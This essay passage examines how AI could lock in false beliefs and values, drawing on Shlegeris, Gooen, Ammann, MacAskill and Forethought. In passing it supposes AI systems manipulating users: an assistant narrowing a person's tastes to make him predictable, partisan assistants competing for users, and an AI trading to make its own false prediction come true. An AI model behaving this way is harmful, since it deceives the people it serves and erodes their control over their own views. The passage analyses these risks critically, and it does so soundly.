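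The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has imagined a future in which AI never seizes power, no dictator emerges and everyone shares in the wealth, but religious communities use AI to isolate themselves. AI-made entertainment and advertising could make the outside world so manipulative that religious parents would be right to fear it. AI would also make it easier to withdraw, because it could write thousands of gripping novels that fit a church's teaching, tutor children brilliantly in mathematics without mentioning evolution, and watch for signs of doubt. Today, children from closed communities often end up with worse jobs because of their isolation, but that disadvantage would disappear if nobody needed to work. If medicine also ended ageing, the same elders could run the same church a thousand years from now and still teach that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

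This is clearly a case of an entrenched false belief, but less clearly a case of a false belief changing anyone's values. The founders of such a community already value their faith above accuracy, and they use AI to protect a belief that the faith requires. The second premise applies better to their descendants, who would grow up with both the belief and the values and never meet anyone who lacked them. Shlegeris's scenario is troubling even without that premise, since a community with ordinary values could still spend a thousand years acting on false beliefs.

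Gooen tells a political story, which he labels speculative fiction, that opens in 2028. Supporters of Donald Trump, the far left and the centre each use an AI assistant that shares their outlook. A more accurate assistant exists, but it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to. At first it wins money by betting against the others. The rivals respond by matching its forecasts on precise, near-term questions, where they would otherwise keep losing, and by developing worldviews that no bet can test. They then compete for undecided people. Eventually nearly everyone with money or power relies permanently on one assistant, and the assistants divide up the future through trade.

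Fox News viewers who watched CNN for a month mostly returned to their old channel and opinions, so people would plausibly stay with an assistant that suits them. Permanent lock-in is less plausible, because it would require each assistant to keep its users however much their lives change, and no developer to find it profitable to win them over with something better.

### Legitimate and illegitimate changes of value

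Parents, teachers and friends change people's values all the time, and few would want to stop them. To explain what is wrong with the changes in these scenarios, the researcher Nora Ammann judges a change by how it happens, not by whether the new values are good. In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, she calls a change illegitimate if something seriously impeded the person's ability to steer the process and correct its course. By this standard, someone who learns to love jazz by going to concerts has changed legitimately, while someone who loves it because a cult drugged and pressured her has not.

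AI could cause illegitimate changes without anyone intending them. Suppose a company rewards an assistant for predicting what its user wants. The assistant can improve its predictions by learning more about the user or by making the user more predictable. Ammann imagines an assistant that gradually narrows a person's tastes until he always asks for a burger and fries. A commenter on her essay objects that most recommendation systems choose only the item a person is most likely to click next, so any narrowing they cause is an accident. The danger grows when developers train systems to achieve results over many interactions, because changing the user can then help the system succeed.

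Ammann adds in the abstract of *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI should not prevent legitimate value changes either. Shlegeris's closed communities would not meet this standard, at least for the children, even if no AI ever told them anything they did not already believe.

Her criterion works less well for honest mistakes. Suppose a report misprints a minority's share of local murders as 20% instead of 2%. A woman reads it, decides to learn more and joins a campaign. Nobody manipulates her, and she could leave at any time. After ten years she cares much less about the minority's welfare, and that doesn't change when someone finally shows her the correct figure.

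If steering the process only requires being free to stop, her change was legitimate. That seems wrong, since she would never have begun without the typing error. If steering also requires knowing the facts that would have made her want to stop, her change was illegitimate, but then so is much of everyone's moral development, because nobody grows up with entirely accurate beliefs.

The comment on Ammann's essay suggests comparing people's values with those they would have developed without the AI. Similarly, one could ask what the woman would value if she had never seen the report. This would reveal the effect of the error, but it would also count a change as bad if it came from reading a true and moving book, and the comment acknowledges that the approach could block good changes. A better question is what she would value if she had read the same report with the correct figure. That isolates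 the effect of the falsehood, though nobody can rerun her life to make the comparison.

Nobody meant to mislead her, but this makes little difference to lock-in, because a government that preserved her later values would still preserve the effect of a typing error.

### Reasons to expect correction

The best reason to think that false beliefs would not last may be that accurate AI is more useful than inaccurate AI. A company or army that relied on inaccurate AI would lose to one that didn't. Even in Gooen's story, competition forces every assistant to be right about anything that people can soon check. But an assistant that is right about how to build bridges can still be wrong about history, so its usefulness guarantees its accuracy only where mistakes would harm its users.

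People may also want to know the truth. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), thinks people often choose the truth when the choice is clear enough. He also suggests they will more readily support a reliable method before they know its results, because they expect it to confirm what they already believe. A government might therefore agree to consult an impartial AI about a minority if it decided before the AI had reached a conclusion. Shlegeris is more pessimistic. He thinks most people will keep a belief central to their identity and find another AI, rather than follow the principle of believing what a wiser version of themselves would believe.

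MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, argues that not everyone would have to be keen on reflection from the start, because a little reflection can lead to more, just as a short hold on power can lead to a longer one. Leaders who paused AI development for a month might discover how much they did not understand and extend the pause. A commenter replied that the two cases differ because rulers who entrench themselves want the same thing throughout, while leaders who pause to think may come to want something else, including an end to the pause. The reply seems right, and the leaders most attached to a false belief are probably the least likely to start reflecting.

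Some false beliefs also have harmful consequences whatever people want. Forethought describes two further limits on collective delusion. Sustaining it has always taken a lot of human work, so a regime needs willing accomplices, and people eventually learn to distrust sources that mislead them. AI could weaken both limits by doing the accomplices' work and changing its methods faster than people adapt. A government that ruled the whole world would also have no rivals to exploit its mistakes. AI systems might even manufacture evidence for false beliefs. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) gives the example of an AI that makes a false market prediction come true by trading on it.

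### Beliefs that face no test

Some false beliefs would survive even in a world with accurate AI and plenty of competition, because holding them does not disadvantage the believers or because no event could disprove them.

| False belief | Why events may never correct it |
|---|---|
| The minority would attack us without the restrictions | The restrictions stay in place, so nobody finds out |
| These beings do not suffer | The beings bear the cost of the mistake |
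| Our ancestors did nothing wrong | No practical task depends on the answer |
| This plan will pay off in ten thousand years | The result comes too late |

The false beliefs that can become entrenched include many that matter most to morality. Propagandists have excluded people from moral concern by making claims about whether a group is dangerous, whether it can suffer and whether it deserved what happened to it. If a society restricts a group it believes is dangerous and fifty years pass without an attack, those who support the restriction will see it as a success, even if the group was never dangerous.

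Better AI may not help much with such questions. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* points out that developers can improve a forecasting tool by checking its forecasts, but have no similar way to check whether a philosophical argument clarifies a problem or just satisfies the reader. Training on users' approval could simply reward persuasion. People might also come to rely on a poor tool because it arrived first, and it could then keep recommending itself. Forethought proposes tools whose workings outsiders can inspect, so that people have a reason other than habit to trust them.

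Its most serious example concerns digital minds. People may have to decide whether AI systems are conscious before anyone has a reliable way to tell. If they wrongly decide that the systems are conscious, they could hand much of the universe to machines that feel nothing. The opposite mistake could lead them to mistreat enormous numbers of conscious beings, and it would cause no practical failure, such as a lost harvest or a lost war, that might expose it. The victims might not be able to correct the mistake either, since their designers could have made them say that they were content.
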